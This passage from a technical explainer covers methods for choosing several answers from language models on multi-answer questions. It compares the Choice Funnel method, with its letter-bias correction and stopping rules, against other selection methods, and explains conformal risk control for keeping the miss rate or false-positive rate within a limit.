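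Selecting too few options isn't always a mistake. In the example, the best set for exact match contains one option, even though the expected number of correct options is 1.75. It seems unlikely that the models were optimizing for exact match, and their shortfall of 1.71 options in biomedicine is large. Still, a shortfall doesn't prove that the underlying confidences are too low.

### How Choice Funnel works

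Xu and colleagues propose a selection method called Choice Funnel for models that return token probabilities. Instead of reading all the options from one set of letter probabilities, where they compete for a total of 1, it selects one option at a time:

1. Show the model the question with the remaining options and read the probability of each letter.
2. Correct the probabilities for the model's preference for certain letters.
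3. Select the most probable option and remove it from the list.
4. After the first selection, add the option "None of the above".
5. Repeat until the model prefers "None of the above" or the option just selected had a probability above 90%.

The correction in step 2 estimates how much probability each letter gets regardless of the option's content, using a sample of questions with the options in different orders. It then divides each letter's observed probability by that estimate. If A usually gets 0.40 and the other three letters 0.20 each, observed probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 become 1.25, 1.50, 0.50 and 0.50, so B now ranks above A.

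In the paper's main text, the 90% rule stops the process when the leading option's probability falls below the threshold, but in its algorithm the process stops when that probability rises above it. The algorithm's version is almost certainly right, since it fits the paper's reasoning that correct options share the probability at the start and the last one left gets most of it. On the headache question, paracetamol might lead with 0.45 at the first step, ibuprofen with 0.60 at the second and aspirin with 0.93 at the third. Stopping above 90% selects all three. Stopping below 90% would end the process at the first step, here and on most questions where good options share the probability.

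The next table gives exact match in percent for five small open models that answer without reasoning. The first-token method selects every option whose letter probability exceeds a fixed cut-off. The yes/no method uses a separate question for each option.

| Model | First-token cut-off | Separate yes/no questions | Choice Funnel | Choice Funnel, model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 14.7 | 16.5 | 20.2 | 2.9 |
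| Phi-3 7B | 3.0 | 25.5 | 29.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.3 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 3.6 |
| Bloomz 7B | 11.3 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | 14.9 | 19.9 | 3.0 |
| Average | 9.8 | 18.9 | 23.5 | 3.3 |

The first-token method needs one call per question. The yes/no method needs one call per option, or 9.4 per question on average. Choice Funnel does better than the yes/no method with about a third as many calls. The paper reports the improvement as almost 30%, which is the average relative gain. The average difference is 4.6 percentage points.

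Correcting for letter preferences lowers the first-token method's average exact match from 9.8% to 6.0%. Within Choice Funnel, the same correction adds 2 to 4 points in the three models where Xu and colleagues tested it separately.

They also tested the two stopping rules on those three models. Without the 90% rule, the process continues until the model chooses "None of the above" or runs out of options.

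| Model | Exact match, both rules | Exact match, "none" only | Jaccard index, both rules | Jaccard index, "none" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | 29.3 | 29.2 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9 | 19.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Bloomz 7B | 20.2 | 12.2 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The paper recommends using both rules, which is right for exact match. For overlap with the key, all three models do better without the 90% rule, because it often stops the process while correct options remain. Without it, Llama selects 86% of the correct options instead of 56%. Dropping the rule also leads to more wrong selections and about twice as many calls.

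The 90% rule may suit larger models even less. Ma and colleagues found that larger and further-trained models give nearly all the probability to one label at each step, even when several apply. Such a model could pass 90% on its first choice and stop there.

Choice Funnel returns a set of options without a confidence for each one. The probability at which it selects an option depends on which other options are still in the list, so 0.60 at the second step doesn't mean the option has a 60% chance of being correct. The yes/no questions are better for a user who needs per-option confidences. With a correction curve and a well-chosen cut-off, they might also reach Choice Funnel's exact-match score, but the comparison doesn't include that setup.

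### Selecting sets with a guaranteed error rate

Some users care more about keeping errors within a limit, such as missing no more than 10% of the correct options, than about getting the best average score. Conformal risk control chooses a cut-off that guarantees such a limit on average, even if the confidences are badly calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies it to a multi-answer task, recognising which objects appear in a photo. The program selects every object whose score reaches the cut-off, and the error for a photo is the share of its objects that the program misses.

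The user needs $n$ held-out questions. For each possible cut-off $t$, let $\hat R(t)$ be the average error on them, and let $B$ be the largest error that any question can have. Overman and Bayati, who use the method to decide when a cheap model should hand over to a stronger one, give the condition for a limit $\alpha$ as

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The added term allows for the new question having the largest possible error. With 200 held-out questions, a largest possible error of 1 and a limit of 10%, the average share missed on the held-out questions must be at most (0.10 × 201 − 1)/200, or 9.55%.

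Suppose the model misses 14% of the correct options with a cut-off of 0.50, 9.8% with 0.35 and 8.9% with 0.25. The user chooses 0.25 because it is the highest cut-off that meets the condition; a miss rate of 9.8% is slightly too high. In the running example, this cut-off selects A, B and C. With a limit of 10%, the method needs at least nine held-out questions, and with exactly nine it allows no misses.

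The guarantee limits the average miss rate over many questions to 10%, so the model may miss more than that on a particular question or subject. It also requires the new questions to come from the same mix as the held-out ones. If the held-out questions are general medicine and the new ones are oncology, the limit may not hold.

Applying a logistic correction with a positive $b$ to every option doesn't change the selected sets here, because the cut-off moves with the confidences. Better ranking matters because a model whose confidences don't separate right options from wrong ones can meet the limit only by selecting nearly every option.

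To limit wrong selections instead, the user can define the error as the number of wrong options selected. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) develops guarantees of this kind. Wrong selections can only increase as the cut-off falls, so the user now takes the lowest cut-off that meets the condition. With eight options per question, 200 held-out questions and a limit of 0.5 wrong selections per question, the average number of wrong selections on the held-out questions must be at most (0.5 × 201 − 8)/200, or about 0.46.

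The share of selected options that are wrong is harder to control. If the only selected option is wrong, adding a correct one reduces the share from 100% to 50%, so moving the cut-off to admit more options can lower the share as well as raise it. The basic condition relies on an error that moves in only one direction, and *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* points to separate methods for errors that don't.

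The same procedure can ensure that the selection contains every correct option on at least 90% of questions, if the error is defined as 1 when any correct option is missing and 0 otherwise. This suits a reviewer who will check the selected options and delete the wrong ones, but it doesn't guarantee an exact match, because the selection may include any number of wrong options.
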